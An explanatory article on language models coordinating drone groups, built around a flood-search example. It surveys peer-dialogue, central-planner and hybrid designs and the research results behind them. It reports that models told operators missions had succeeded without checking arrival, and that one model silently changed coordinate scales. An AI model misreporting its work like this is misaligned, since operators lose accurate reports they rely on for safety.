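# Language models as coordinators of drone groups

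## How a group of drones coordinates

A drone group is two or more uncrewed aircraft working on one mission, such as inspecting infrastructure, monitoring farmland or searching for missing people. The aircraft need ways to share sensor data, divide the work, and change that division when something new turns up. Traditional systems do this with software written for one application. According to *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), this software requires substantial engineering effort and offers little flexibility when the aircraft or the mission changes.

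Since 2023, researchers have been adding large language models to drone systems so that a person can state a mission in ordinary words. These models learn to predict text, and they can also produce plans, messages and calls to other software. Many current ones accept images too. People in the field disagree about how much of the coordination the model should take over and which decisions should stay with a person.

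### Four drones, six sites

Suppose a river floods a small town overnight. Floodwater may have stranded people at six sites: a school (A), a care home (B), a footbridge (C), a caravan park (D), a farm (E) and a pumping station (F). The rescue service has four drones in a car park on high ground. Drones 1, 2 and 3 carry ordinary cameras, and Drone 4 carries a thermal camera. Each battery lasts about 25 minutes. The controller, who runs the search, types a single instruction to look at all six sites, starting with the care home, and report where people need a boat.

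The cycle begins with an observation. Drone 1 climbs above the car park, and its camera shows water up to the ground-floor windows of the care home. Software on the drone turns this into a message with the time, the drone's position and battery level, what the camera picked up, and the image detector's confidence. Message passing is the exchange of such messages between drones or between a drone and a planner.

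The next step is task allocation, which decides which drone does which task and in what order. Drone 4 has a thermal camera, so it gets the care home. Drone 1 gets the school and then the farm, Drone 2 the footbridge and then the pumping station, and Drone 3 the caravan park. Each site is now a target, which in a search simply means a place or object that a drone has to visit or observe.

Drone 4 reaches the care home and reports four warm patches on the flat roof, with a detector confidence of 0.7. The patches could be people or ventilation outlets, so the task needs follow-up. Follow-up means checking a result and then closing the task, repeating it, reassigning it or creating a new one. Here it creates a new task, a closer look with an ordinary camera, which goes to Drone 2 because it is the nearest drone that has one. Drone 2 postpones its visit to the pumping station and flies to the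 care home. Its images show four people waving, and the controller sends a boat. The pumping station still needs a visit, so the cycle starts again.

*UAVGENT* (2026) describes a forest search for a missing person in which a language model generates search points inside an area that an officer has specified. When the drones report finding nothing, the model gives them new tasks. When one of them detects the person, the model changes the objective from searching to assisting and sends all the drones to that location.

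Allocation is the step with the most mathematics behind it. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how drone fleets get their tasks, represents it as a table in which $x_{ij} = 1$ if drone $i$ serves task $j$ and $x_{ij} = 0$ if it does not. For the flood, the table has four rows, one per drone, and six columns, one per site. If each site gets exactly one drone, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ ways to fill it in. A drone with more than one site can visit them in different orders, and counting these raises the number of possible plans to 60,480.

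Many of those plans break a physical limit. Every drone has a maximum speed, any two drones must stay a minimum distance apart, the battery has to last the trip and the radio link has to hold. Han and colleagues define the best remaining plan as the one with the lowest score, which is a weighted sum of mission time, energy, delay, safety risk, communication cost and loss of privacy, minus a term for service quality. Choosing the weights takes judgement, because no formula determines how long the farm may wait so that the care home gets a drone sooner. The controller's instruction roughly settles this, but something has to turn that instruction into numerical weights.

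### Fast layers and slow layers

A drone is kept in the air by its flight controller, which is separate from the cycle described so far. This small onboard computer reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors. It runs entirely on the aircraft and keeps working if the language model, the internet or the radio link fails. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports that the flight controller makes hundreds of corrections a second, while the model in its system, which commands one aircraft at a time, takes on the order of a second for each decision.

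Collision avoidance belongs with the fast software for the same reason. Two drones flying towards each other at 10 metres a second each close a 40-metre gap in two seconds.

Researchers have tried giving a language model more direct control of the robots. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the wider field, cites a test in which GPT-4 chose each step for a team of robots. With eight robots, it succeeded in 20% of trials on a map of rooms and in none in a maze, and each step took 15 to 30 seconds. The percentages are probably out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much stronger. The pattern the survey finds in successful systems has held up better: the model writes something durable, such as a formula for the group's shape, a short program or a list of coordinates, and conventional controllers then execute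 it at their own speed.

Even 2026 models have trouble timing their actions. Ramos Silva and Burke asked eleven model configurations to take off in simulation, hover for about ten seconds and land. Across 110 flights, the hover lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 flights came within two seconds of the requested time. The models had no clock and no function for waiting, so they could only let time pass by issuing another command, such as a request for the drone's position.

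Language models did worse on long flights. In one test, a script without a language model uploaded a survey of nearly 38 minutes to the autopilot, and the aircraft finished it even though the controlling program was absent for four minutes. When language models supervised a shorter survey, three of nine scored attempts passed. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the state of the mission should also report on it. For the flood, ordinary software would then keep the list of searched and unsearched sites, and a model would read that list instead of reconstructing it from the conversation.

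### What goes into the model and what comes out

A prompt is the text, and sometimes the images, that a language model receives before it answers. In the flood example, it might contain the controller's instruction, the six locations and the latest message from each drone. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can take in at once. A model does not by itself retain anything between answers, so the surrounding software has to resend any earlier report that matters.

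Most systems need the model's answer in a form that other software can read. One such form is structured output, which is an answer in fixed fields, such as "drone: 4, site: B, altitude: 40". Another is a tool call, in which the model names a function, such as "take off", "go to location" or "land", and fills in its inputs. An ordinary program then runs the function, and the result goes back into the prompt. The program can also reject the call, for instance if the location is outside the permitted area.

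Ramos Silva and Burke's system sends the model descriptions of 98 such functions with every request, which adds about 22,000 tokens each time. When they tested small models on a laptop, one timed out in all three attempts while still processing these descriptions, before completing a single turn.

The wording of a function's result matters just as much. In the same study, the most common failure, with 20 cases, came from a movement function that returned "success" when the aircraft accepted the command, not when it arrived. The function's description explained this and included an instruction to check for arrival, but in all 20 cases the models issued the next command without checking and reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In the flood search, a model making this mistake would mark the care home as searched when no drone had reached it. The remedy is an independent check,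 one that does not rely on the model that produced the report. A simple rule comparing the drone's recorded position with the site's coordinates would be enough.

### Where a language model can enter the cycle

A model can take part at every step, and at every step conventional software can do some or all of the work.

| Step | What a language model can do | What conventional software can do |
|---|---|---|
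| Observation | Interpret an image ("people on a roof, water rising") | Detect shapes, record time and position |
| Message | Write or read free text | Send fixed fields |
| Allocation | Assign drones to sites, or turn an instruction into constraints | Search for the best plan within the constraints |
| Flight | Call functions such as "go to location" | Plan the path, keep drones apart, stabilise each aircraft |
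| Report | Summarise the findings for the controller | Log positions, battery levels and images |
| Follow-up | Propose a second look or a new task | Confirm arrival, flag sites that no drone has visited |

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, define five levels of model involvement. At level 1 the model only interprets the pilot's instruction. At level 2 it also plans the route, and at level 3 the detailed path. At level 4 it coordinates the control systems, and at level 5 it flies the mission by itself. Yuan and colleagues place their own system at level 1 and leave all the planning to conventional algorithms, because they judge current models too limited for safety-critical work. Ramos Silva and Burke place theirs at level 4, with a human safety pilot standing by.

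Systems also differ in how long the model stays involved. Of 22 earlier drone systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, 12 use the model once per instruction. It produces a program, a mission file or an interpreted command, and has no further part in the flight. Such a system can plan the first round of the flood search, but it won't revise the plan after the warm patches appear unless a person asks.

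Three designs are common for drone groups. In peer dialogue, each drone has its own language-model agent, and the agents agree on a plan by exchanging messages. With a central planner, one language model receives all the reports and assigns work to every drone. In a hybrid design, the language model interprets the mission, and conventional algorithms allocate tasks or control flight.

The surveys use some of these words differently. Li and colleagues usually use "hybrid" to mean a central language model combined with language models on the individual robots, which is closer to a mixture of peer dialogue and central planning. Han and colleagues sort systems into four types by how they make dispatch decisions. A pipeline passes the mission through ordered stages, global assignment assigns all tasks from one overall view, decentralised dispatch lets the drones choose their tasks, and divide-and-conquer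 splits a large mission into parts and rejoins them. They add that in all four types, specialised modules, not the language model, must guarantee that a plan is physically possible.

### Which decisions a person takes

Human approval means a person must agree before a specified action happens. Under human supervision, the drones act unless a person who is watching intervenes. In unattended operation, no person approves or watches the group's decisions after launch.

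Published systems give people different roles. Li and colleagues describe one by Hunt and colleagues in which language models discuss a plan and a person must approve it before anything moves. If the person objects, the models discuss the objection. In another system, called VADER, a robot that runs into trouble posts a request for help, and either a person or another robot can respond. Yuan and colleagues let the pilot change the output of every planning stage, and a safety pilot then monitors the flight and can take over.

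One mission can use a different arrangement for each decision. In the flood search, the controller might have to approve any descent below 30 metres over the care home, since a low drone could frighten or injure the people on the roof. Moving Drone 2 from the pumping station to the care home could happen under supervision, with the new plan appearing on the controller's screen and taking effect after ten seconds unless the controller stops it. Responding to a low battery requires neither approval nor supervision. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, software sends the aircraft home at 25% charge and lands it at 10%, without consulting a person or a language model.

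So a label such as "autonomous" or "human in the loop" means little unless you know which decision it covers. The ten seconds also matter, because if a new plan takes effect at once, a person watching the screen can correct it only after the drones have begun to act on it.

### Simulation, indoor flight and outdoor flight

Simulated missions are the best source of success rates because they are easy to repeat under identical conditions. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports 255 simulated missions with several drones, more than any team could easily fly in reality. The group located the incident 95.7% of the time across three different models. But this success rate applies only to the conditions simulated. According to Li and colleagues, simulators typically treat a language model's answer as instantaneous and often assume that every message arrives and that sensors are free of noise.

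*MultiUAV-Plat* (2026), a simulated test platform for planning with several drones, gives the model only information it could plausibly have observed and checks the result with rules hidden from the model. Without these measures, a model can plan the flood search from a complete map of where everyone is, or pass the test just by reporting success.

Indoor flight adds real motors, batteries and radio, but it often removes the problem of locating the drones. FlockGPT, a formation system in Li and colleagues' survey, flew eight small drones with a motion-capture system, in which fixed cameras track every aircraft. A flooded town has no such cameras. Indoor flight also involves no rain or gusts, and the distances are short.

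Outdoor flight brings these difficulties back. In field trials by Cladera and colleagues, as described by Li and colleagues, performance fell because wind-blown leaves disrupted a laser sensor, the detector misidentified objects and communications dropped out. None of these problems had appeared in simulation. Outdoor flights also vary widely in how controlled the conditions are. Ramos Silva and Burke flew two of their three aircraft outdoors, but inside a 20-foot netted cage with a safety pilot holding a radio override. They scored 27 flights on real aircraft, of which 25 passed, compared with about a thousand in simulation. They treat the real flights as demonstrations that the system can work and decline to calculate a success rate from them.

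A direct comparison supports that caution. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) gave a single drone the same object-search task ten times in simulation and ten times in real flight. The drone succeeded nine times in simulation and seven times in reality, and some of the real failures came from imprecise flight control and errors in locating the object. The difference in success rate could easily be chance, but these causes are more informative because neither is related to the quality of the language model's plan.

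Going from one real drone to several can fail for reasons that a simulator would usually leave out. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a language model commanded four drones in simulation but only two in real flight, because each real drone acts as its own Wi-Fi access point with a fixed address, and more than two interfered with one another.

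### How much of the research has left simulation

In their survey, Li and colleagues find that most studies test their systems in simulation and relatively few use physical teams. Of the twelve representative systems they compared in detail, those tested on real robots typically used two to eight, and none clearly used more than ten. The survey covers ground robots and robot arms as well as drones, and they list real drones for only three of the twelve systems: eight for FlockGPT, five for another formation system called LLM-Flock, and one for the system by Cladera and colleagues.

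Two narrower counts support the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues list seven earlier drone implementations: two ran in a simulator, four used small drones indoors, and one flew a group of small drones outdoors in formation. Ramos Silva and Burke counted 59 pairings of a system with a family of language models across the 22 earlier systems they list, and 9 of those pairings involved a real aircraft. Both teams compiled their lists to show what their own system adds, and the lists overlap, so they are not independent confirmation. They also leave out systems that companies or armed forces have flown without publishing a paper.

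Li and colleagues compared twelve systems, and only one, by Cladera and colleagues, was tested in the field. It consisted of one drone and one ground vehicle.

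## The case for drones that talk to one another

Peer dialogue leaves the plan to the drones' own agents, with no planner above them.

### Why give every drone an agent?

A central planner is a single point of failure. If the computer in the car park loses power, the four drones in the flood search have nothing to assign their work. With an agent on every drone, the remaining three can still redistribute the sites when one drops out. *D-VLC* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for mixed teams of robots, adds that central planning causes delays because the robots have to wait for a joint planning round. A robot with its own agent can decide as soon as its situation changes. The protection against failure depends on where the agents run, though. If all four drones call the same model over a shared internet connection, they all stop when that connection is lost.

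Each drone also has information that the others lack, such as its battery level or the view behind the school. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) points out that robots can't always exchange whole maps or images, and that conversation lets them condense what they have observed. The message "East side of the school roof clear, trees hide the west side" is about 60 characters long, while a photograph of the same roof takes up megabytes.

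Language also helps when the drones are of different makes. Robots have traditionally exchanged bids, plans and observations through protocols that engineers define in advance. In a shared conversation, according to the same survey, a new agent only has to read messages and post its own. Suppose a neighbouring fire service lends the flood search a fifth drone with a loudspeaker. Its agent posts the drone's equipment and battery level, and the other agents can use that information without a new message format. According to the survey, this works only if someone keeps the shared message board running. The whole group then depends on a single component again.

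Finally, people can read the messages, so a controller can follow the discussion, correct it or take part in it. *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), which describes the best-known system of this type, tested this with one real robot arm and one person sorting blocks together. The pair succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected errors in the arm's messages and scene descriptions, and in 13 of 20 when the person let the errors stand. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but the main cause of trouble was the object detector, and its mistakes were visible in plain text. However, the messages don't show how the model arrived at them.

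### From private prompts to permitted actions

RoCo also gives the clearest description of how a dialogue becomes a plan. Mandi and colleagues built it for robot arms working at a table, but most of the steps also apply to drones.

Each agent begins with a private prompt that has the same structure for every robot but different content. It contains the overall task, the record of earlier rounds, the robot's abilities and limits, instructions on how to reply, the robot's current observation and, if the last plan failed, why it failed. For Drone 4 in the flood search, the abilities would include the thermal camera, and the observation would include the four warm patches on the care home roof.

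One agent then posts a proposal, and the others reply in turn. Every reply goes into the prompts of the agents that follow, so information from one robot reaches the rest.

The discussion needs a stopping rule. In RoCo, each agent must end its message by either passing the discussion on or writing the final plan, and it may write the plan only after every agent has replied at least once. Mandi and colleagues designed this rule to produce a plan after a finite number of messages, but it doesn't prevent agents from passing the discussion on indefinitely. A fixed limit on the number of messages would therefore be a sensible addition for drones with 25 minutes of battery.

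The agent that ends the discussion summarises the plan, with one task for each robot. There is no separate vote on this summary. Ordinary software then checks it in a fixed order:

1. Is the plan in the required format?
2. Does each action respect the rules of the task and the robot's limits?
3. Can each arm physically reach its goal?
4. Would any arms collide?
5. If the plan includes a path, is every point on it reachable and free of collisions?

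If a check fails, the software adds the reason to every agent's prompt and the discussion resumes. After a maximum number of failed attempts, the round ends and no robot moves. A plan that passes goes to a conventional motion planner, which computes the movements of all the arms together, so RoCo relies on a central component for motion even though its discussion is decentralised.

The agents did better on most tasks when they were told why a plan had been rejected. Mandi and colleagues ran a version in which the agents learned that a plan had failed but not why. Success at making a sandwich fell from 80% to 35%, although these runs had twice as many rounds to finish the task. Success also fell on four of the other five tasks, in some cases only slightly.

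For drones, the third check would test whether the battery will last the trip, and the fourth whether two aircraft would come too close to each other. The agents supply the inputs to these checks. In an example from Han and colleagues, a language model turns "inspect the blocked bridge and avoid dense residential blocks" into waypoints, forbidden regions and priorities.

### A blocked site

In the flood search, for example, drone 3 might reach the caravan park and find smoke over the whole site, probably from a burning gas bottle. Its agent would post: "Caravan park blocked by smoke. Ordinary camera shows nothing on the ground. Battery 70%. Who has a thermal camera free?"

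Drone 4 has finished at the care home, and its agent answers, "Thermal camera free, battery 55%. Can take the caravan park and still return." Drone 2's agent writes, "Pumping station still on my list, battery 35%. Drone 3 is nearer and has more charge." Drone 1's agent writes, "School searched, nobody visible. Continuing to the farm." Every agent has now replied once, so Drone 3's agent may close the discussion. It writes a plan that sends Drone 4 to the caravan park, Drone 3 to the pumping station, Drone 1 to the farm and Drone 2 back to the car park.

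All four sites and batteries pass the software's checks, but Drones 3 and 4 would cross too close together at the same height. The software reports this to the agents, and Drone 3's agent proposes flying 20 metres higher. The second plan passes. The software then turns each line of the plan into a function call, such as "go to location" with the pumping station's coordinates and an altitude of 60 metres. The controller sees the new plan on the screen, along with the messages that led to it.

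Drone 3 couldn't have arranged this swap from its own data, which didn't show that Drone 4 was free or that Drone 2 was low on charge. A central planner that received the same four reports could also have arranged it.

### The first systems and what followed them

Mandi and colleagues at Columbia University published RoCo in 2023. They tested it with GPT-4 on six simulated tabletop tasks, running each 20 times, and success rates ranged from 44% for packing groceries to 95% for sweeping the floor. A single planner with full information scored higher on four of the six tasks. RoCo involved no drones, and its agents worked from written descriptions of the scene. Later researchers kept the shared discussion and tried to add what RoCo lacked, mainly images and movement through unknown buildings.

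The next step was to put a dialogue on several real robots. *Conversational Language Models for Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Coordination* (Hunt, Godfrey and Soorati, 2024) demonstrated this with two small wheeled robots that had bins on top and were to collect rubbish after a conference lunch. Both agents received a map of which rooms connect. In the published example, a supervisor wrote that people would soon leave the eating area for two meeting rooms. One agent, Bob, proposed two routes, and the other, Alice, objected that one route skipped a connection on the map. They agreed on a corrected plan and asked the supervisor to approve it, which the supervisor did. The software then extracted a list of rooms for each robot.

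In the demonstration, a single Python program made all the GPT-4 calls, so the robots were separate participants in the dialogue but not independent computers. Hunt and colleagues also had to instruct the agents to negotiate, because the model's default replies are polite and rarely contradict anyone. Their paper is a proof of concept and gives no success rate.

Their survey from the same year discusses only two examples of robots coordinating with each other through language, RoCo and these cleaning robots, and describes the area as not well explored.

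In November 2023, China Daily's *Research allows UAV swarms to talk in group chat* described an experiment at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an in which a person asked five drones to find a key in a field. In the Bangkok Post's more detailed account, three drones offered to search, and two with grippers offered to fetch. Each drone used an agent based on InternLM, a Chinese open-source language model. When a camera drone found something, it sent a photograph to the chat. The group sent a drone with a gripper to pick up the key only after the person confirmed that it was the right one.

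The reports present the chats' readability as one of the main benefits. Zhang, in *Chinese team creates drones with ‘human brains’ able to tackle complex tasks*, writes that the chats help make the machines' thinking transparent to people. But the evidence for the experiment is thin, and it comes from the university, through interviews, a post on its WeChat account and a demonstration video. None of the reports states how many attempts the drones made or how often they succeeded, and the Bangkok Post mentions five drones in one place and four in another. Zhao Bin, a team member, estimated that a typical application would appear in two years, which would have been late 2025.

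Within about a year, the group behind the best-known drone dialogue moved away from dialogue. In *COHERENT*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024), who include Zhao Bin and the project's leader, Li Xuelong, gave the planning to one central task assigner. Each robot kept its own language model, but only to choose its next action and report back. They argued that the prompts in a dialogue grow too long as robots and rounds are added, and their design beat both of the decentralised systems they tested it against.

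### D-VLC

Zhou and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the company Differential Robotics, returned to decentralised control in July 2026. Their team has two drones and one mobile manipulator, a ground robot with an arm. The drones search quickly, but only the ground robot can open doors, and it explores slowly. All three robots were simulated.

A mission starts with one robot as leader. Its vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks. The other two robots' agents review the proposal. They must reject any subtask that no robot can perform, and they can point out an omission in at most 25 words. The leader then revises the list. A reviewer may not repeat an objection and must approve the proposal even if the leader has failed to resolve it. Zhou and colleagues added this rule to keep repeated objections from stalling the discussion.

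Once the team has its subtasks, most of the discussion ends, and each robot repeats its own cycle without waiting for the others. The model examines a panoramic image for anything relevant to the task. If it finds something, the robot deals with it or, if it lacks the ability, broadcasts a request for help that gives the location and the ability required. Otherwise, the model picks the next place to explore from a list of candidates. Conventional software checks that choice against the other robots' goals, then plans the path. The robots also send each other compact updates with positions, goals, pieces of map and short descriptions of rooms. D-VLC therefore combines peer dialogue and hybrid design, with free discussion at the start and mostly structured messages afterwards.

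Zhou and colleagues tested it on three tasks: finding survivors in disaster ruins, a clock and the garage in a home, and a toilet in a hospital. In one home trial, a drone found the clock, but then a closed door blocked the way to an unexplored area. The drone sent the door's location with a request for help. The ground robot opened the door, and the team found the garage.

The baseline, called Geometric Greedy, explores whichever candidate is expected to reveal the most new area and otherwise uses the same software as D-VLC. Each method had 30 trials, and a trial counted as a success only if the robots found every target and opened or handled everything the task required.

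| Method | Successes in 30 trials | Mean time (s) | Mean number of high-level steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Greedy | 20 (66.7%) | 377 | 27.4 |
| D-VLC with GPT-5.4-Mini | 23 (76.7%) | 167 | 13.3 |
| D-VLC with Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 24 (80.0%) | 199 | 15.0 |
| D-VLC with Gemini-3.5-Flash | 25 (83.3%) | 369 | 15.4 |
| D-VLC with Qwen3.5-Flash | 26 (86.7%) | 201 | 22.0 |
| D-VLC with Claude-Opus-4-8 | 27 (90.0%) | 185 | 16.9 |

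The times and steps cover successful trials only. GPT-5.4-Mini was the fastest model but failed most often, and its lead of three successes over the baseline could easily be due to chance. Still, all five models did better than the baseline. Part of the saving came from using the slow ground robot less. It averaged 12.1 steps under the baseline and between 2.4 and 5.0 with the models, which mostly reserved it for jobs that needed an arm.

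However, the results provide little evidence about dialogue. The baseline robots exchanged the same information and checked what each robot could do in the same way. They differed only in how a robot chose where to explore next, so the improvement came from the model's judgement about places. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a version without the opening discussion, or one in which a central planner received all the reports. They did show that images matter, since a version that relied on a text-only model could not read a clock.

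Failures occurred at four stages. The model missed or misidentified an object or doorway, or the software placed a correctly recognised object at the wrong location. Changes to the map and conflicts between the robots' goals sometimes left a robot with nowhere valid to go. Robots also ran out of time or got stuck replanning while navigating or handling a door. Zhou and colleagues give no count for each stage, but they consider perception and recovery from failed actions the main bottlenecks. They also did not measure how lost or delayed messages affect the system, so the argument about a single point of failure remains untested. They leave tests with real robots and larger teams to future work.

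### Is agreement evidence that a plan is right?

Critics of peer dialogue object that agents can agree on a bad plan, and this happened in RoCo. The agents averaged 3.5 attempts per round in the grocery task and 3.1 in a task with a shared rope, so they regularly settled on plans that the software then rejected. D-VLC's rule on repeated objections makes agreement even less reliable, since an approval may only mean that the reviewer has already objected once.

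The number of approvals can be misleading when the reviewing agents miss the same errors. Suppose the flood plan contains an error, and each of the three agents has a 60% chance of noticing it. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is $0.4^3 = 0.064$, or about 6%. If the agents run the same model on the same information and always miss the same errors, the probability stays at 40%, however many agents review the plan. Giving each agent a different role doesn't solve this because, as Hunt and colleagues note in their survey, a role prompt doesn't change the model's knowledge or skills.

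Supporters reply that the reviewers hold different information. Only Drone 2's agent has that drone's battery reading, so only that agent can object that the charge is too low for a long trip. In three of RoCo's six tasks, each robot likewise observes a different part of the scene. A second look can also help when agents have the same information. In the cleaning demonstration, both agents had the map, and Alice's message still corrected Bob's route.

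This reply is sound where the information differs, but D-VLC shows that designers can't assume it does. Zhou and colleagues write that the reviewers compare the leader's proposal with their own observations. But their appendix lists a reviewer's input as the robot's identity, the task, the whole team's abilities and the discussion so far, with no image or observation from that robot. By that description, the two reviewers have almost exactly the same information as the leader.

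In the flood search, the value of an approval depends on what the approving drone has observed. If Drone 4's agent reports that it has searched the caravan park, the agents of Drones 1 and 2 have no basis for agreeing or disagreeing, because neither drone has been there. Drone 3 has been there, but its camera showed only smoke. The controller would learn more from an independent check of Drone 4's recorded position than from all three approvals.

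## The case for one language model planning for the group

In a centrally planned flood search, the four drones would all report to one language model instead of discussing anything with each other. The model would run on a computer in the car park or on a distant server.

### Why put the plan in one place?

Dividing work among four drones requires knowing what all four can do and what they have observed. Liu and colleagues found that a lack of this knowledge was the main reason dialogue failed in their simulated tasks for drones, robot dogs and robot arms. Their agents also treated proposed actions as if they had already happened. In one discussion, the dog's agent suggested putting an apple in the drone's basket, and the drone's agent then suggested taking off, although the dog was still holding the apple. A central planner can avoid this by working from a single record of what the robots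 have actually done.

Central planning also needs fewer messages. In one round of dialogue among $n$ drones, each drone reads a message from each of the other $n-1$, which makes $n(n-1)$ deliveries. A central planner receives $n$ reports and sends $n$ assignments, or $2n$ deliveries. With four drones, dialogue takes 12 deliveries and central planning takes 8; with ten drones, they take 90 and 20.

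A single planner leaves a single log, which makes mistakes easier to trace. In one test in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, drones collected readings from four ground sensors, and the model then had to switch on irrigation if the soil was too dry or the air too hot. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. The log of function calls showed that they erred in opposite directions: GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it shouldn't, and DeepSeek tended not to when it should. (A comparison this simple belongs in ordinary software anyway.)

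Finally, a planner on the ground can be much larger than any model a drone can carry. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) needed 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a small robot computer. The strongest models run in data centres, and their extra ability matters most when the planner has to combine what several drones have found.

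### From a report to the next task

In COHERENT, Liu and colleagues' 2024 system, a central model assigns one subtask at a time to a robot. The robot's own model picks from a list of currently possible actions and reports whether the action worked and whether the subtask is finished. The central model then adjusts the plan. With GPT-4, the system completed 39 of 40 simulated tasks. The team also demonstrated it with three real drones, a robot dog and a robot arm, which together fetched food from a kitchen behind a closed door, but gave no success rate for real robots.

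Later systems kept this loop but gave the planner a stricter set of functions. In *Say the Mission*, from the University of Bologna, the model can list the available devices, read a value such as a drone's position, change a setting, or start an action such as take-off. Some tests add functions that calculate positions for the whole group. As in Ramos Silva and Burke's system, starting an action returns only an acknowledgement, so the model has to check separately whether the drone has arrived.

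A controlling program adds a warning to the prompt when the model treats a task as complete without checking, keeps repeating calls that achieve nothing, or tries to end the mission while drones are still flying or have their motors armed. The Bologna team wrote these warnings after the same failures recurred in early runs.

In the flood search, ordinary software could keep the shared state as a table. Suppose it looks like this ten minutes after take-off:

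| Site | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A, school | Closed | Drone 1 found nobody |
| B, care home | Closed | Drone 2 photographed four people, boat on its way |
| C, footbridge | Closed | Drone 2 found nobody |
| D, caravan park | Assigned | Drone 3 is searching |
| E, farm | Uncertain | Drone 1 reports a shape on a barn roof, confidence 0.6 |
| F, pumping station | Assigned | Drone 2 is on its way |

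The farm needs follow-up, and Drone 4 is free. The model calls a function such as "assign task" with Drone 4, the farm, and a thermal check of the barn roof as inputs. The software confirms that Drone 4 has enough charge and a clear route, then changes the farm's status to "assigned". It doesn't accept a result until the drone's recorded position matches the farm's location.

Drone 4's thermal camera shows one warm shape where Drone 1 reported the outline. The model sends both images to the controller, who dispatches a boat, and the software closes the task. If the thermal image had shown nothing warm, closing the task would have been a mistake, since a person under a wet tarpaulin might look cold. The model should instead have sent Drone 1 in for a closer look and told the controller that the two images conflicted.

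The table also keeps the prompt short. In the Bologna system, every call to the model includes the conversation so far and the results of earlier functions. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model has processed $1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 820{,}000$ tokens of history after 40 rounds. Besides being expensive, a long history can make the answers worse. Iannoli's thesis on the same system, *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents*, warns of this "context rot", which can happen even when everything still fits in the context window. The model's answers may omit a requirement or contradict an earlier decision. COHERENT's planner receives only the last five rounds to save tokens, but when Liu and colleagues removed the history entirely, success fell from 97.5% to 75%.

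### Sending the drones out once

A simpler kind of central planner, such as the one in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, divides the work before take-off and leaves the rest to the drones and the operator. The operator types one sentence, for instance that one of the houses might be on fire. A model at the ground station then marks up to 15 places to inspect on an older aerial map, with one point for each building or vehicle and several spread over a forest or a stretch of water. The operator can see these points before the drones leave.

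A fixed function then divides the points among the drones. It starts with the farthest point and assigns each point to the drone whose round trip would remain shortest. In an early prototype, the model wrote this part of the code itself. One model changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route.

During the flight, a vision-language model checks an image every 16 metres. It receives a question, such as whether flames or smoke are visible, and returns the probability that the answer is yes. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the image and its location go back to the ground station. The model is small enough to run on an onboard computer, although it ran on a laptop in the experiments.

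The 255 simulated missions covered burning buildings, wildfires, vehicle collisions and oil spills, and the group located the incident in 244 of them. The choice of planning model made little difference. In 45 three-drone missions per model, the group succeeded in 44 with gpt-6.1-sol, 42 with qwen3.8-max and 41 with gemini-3.8-flash. The type of incident probably mattered more, since all 30 wildfire and oil-spill missions succeeded but only 11 of the 15 vehicle-collision missions did.

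In five of the 11 failures, the planner put no point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. Sending more drones along routes between the same points wouldn't have helped. A drawback of planning from one picture is that an omission in it affects the whole group. In the other six failures, a drone flew over the incident and the onboard model missed it.

The success rate also doesn't account for false alarms. A mission typically produced 37 reported images, and in the median wildfire mission only 57% of the reported images showed the fire. At that rate, about 16 of 37 images would be false alarms. The UAV-SwarmAgent team chose the questions and thresholds on the same maps they used for testing, so performance on new maps could be worse. The planner doesn't send a second drone to check doubtful images, so the operator has to sort through them.

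### How much time does another drone save?

The UAV-SwarmAgent team also flew the burning-building missions with one to five drones on the same 30 maps. They fitted this formula to the flight time, in seconds, for $N$ drones:

$$T(N) = 332 + \frac{174}{N}$$

The drones split the 174 seconds of work. Adding drones doesn't shorten the other 332 seconds, because each drone has to fly from the base to the search area and back. That round trip is about 2 kilometres at the simulated speed of 6 metres a second.

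For two drones, the formula gives $332 + 174/2 = 419$ seconds. For four, it gives $332 + 174/4 = 375.5$ seconds. Doubling the group therefore saves 43.5 seconds, or about 10%. Even an unlimited number of drones would be only $506/332 \approx 1.52$ times as fast as one. (An example forecast in the paper gives 426 seconds for two drones, slightly more than the formula, without explaining the difference.)

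Planning added an average of about 140 seconds plus 6.7 seconds per drone, bringing the total time to roughly 572 seconds for two drones and 542 for four. The saving falls to 30 seconds, and total time did not differ significantly between successive group sizes beyond two. These totals are somewhat high, because on real drones some of the computing could happen during the flight.

The formula shouldn't be used for much larger groups, because a different curve, in which time falls in proportion to $N^{-0.20}$, fits the results equally well. The two nearly coincide at five drones, but at 20 drones the formula predicts 341 seconds and the other curve about 277.

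The result also depends on the drones visiting only selected points. Photographing an entire map would take one drone 2,432 seconds and five drones 719, so extra drones help much more when the whole area needs searching. The flood search has six known sites and one car park, so it is closer to the selected-point case. A fourth drone might save little time there, but it is still worth sending if it carries the only thermal camera.

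### Should the planner keep giving orders?

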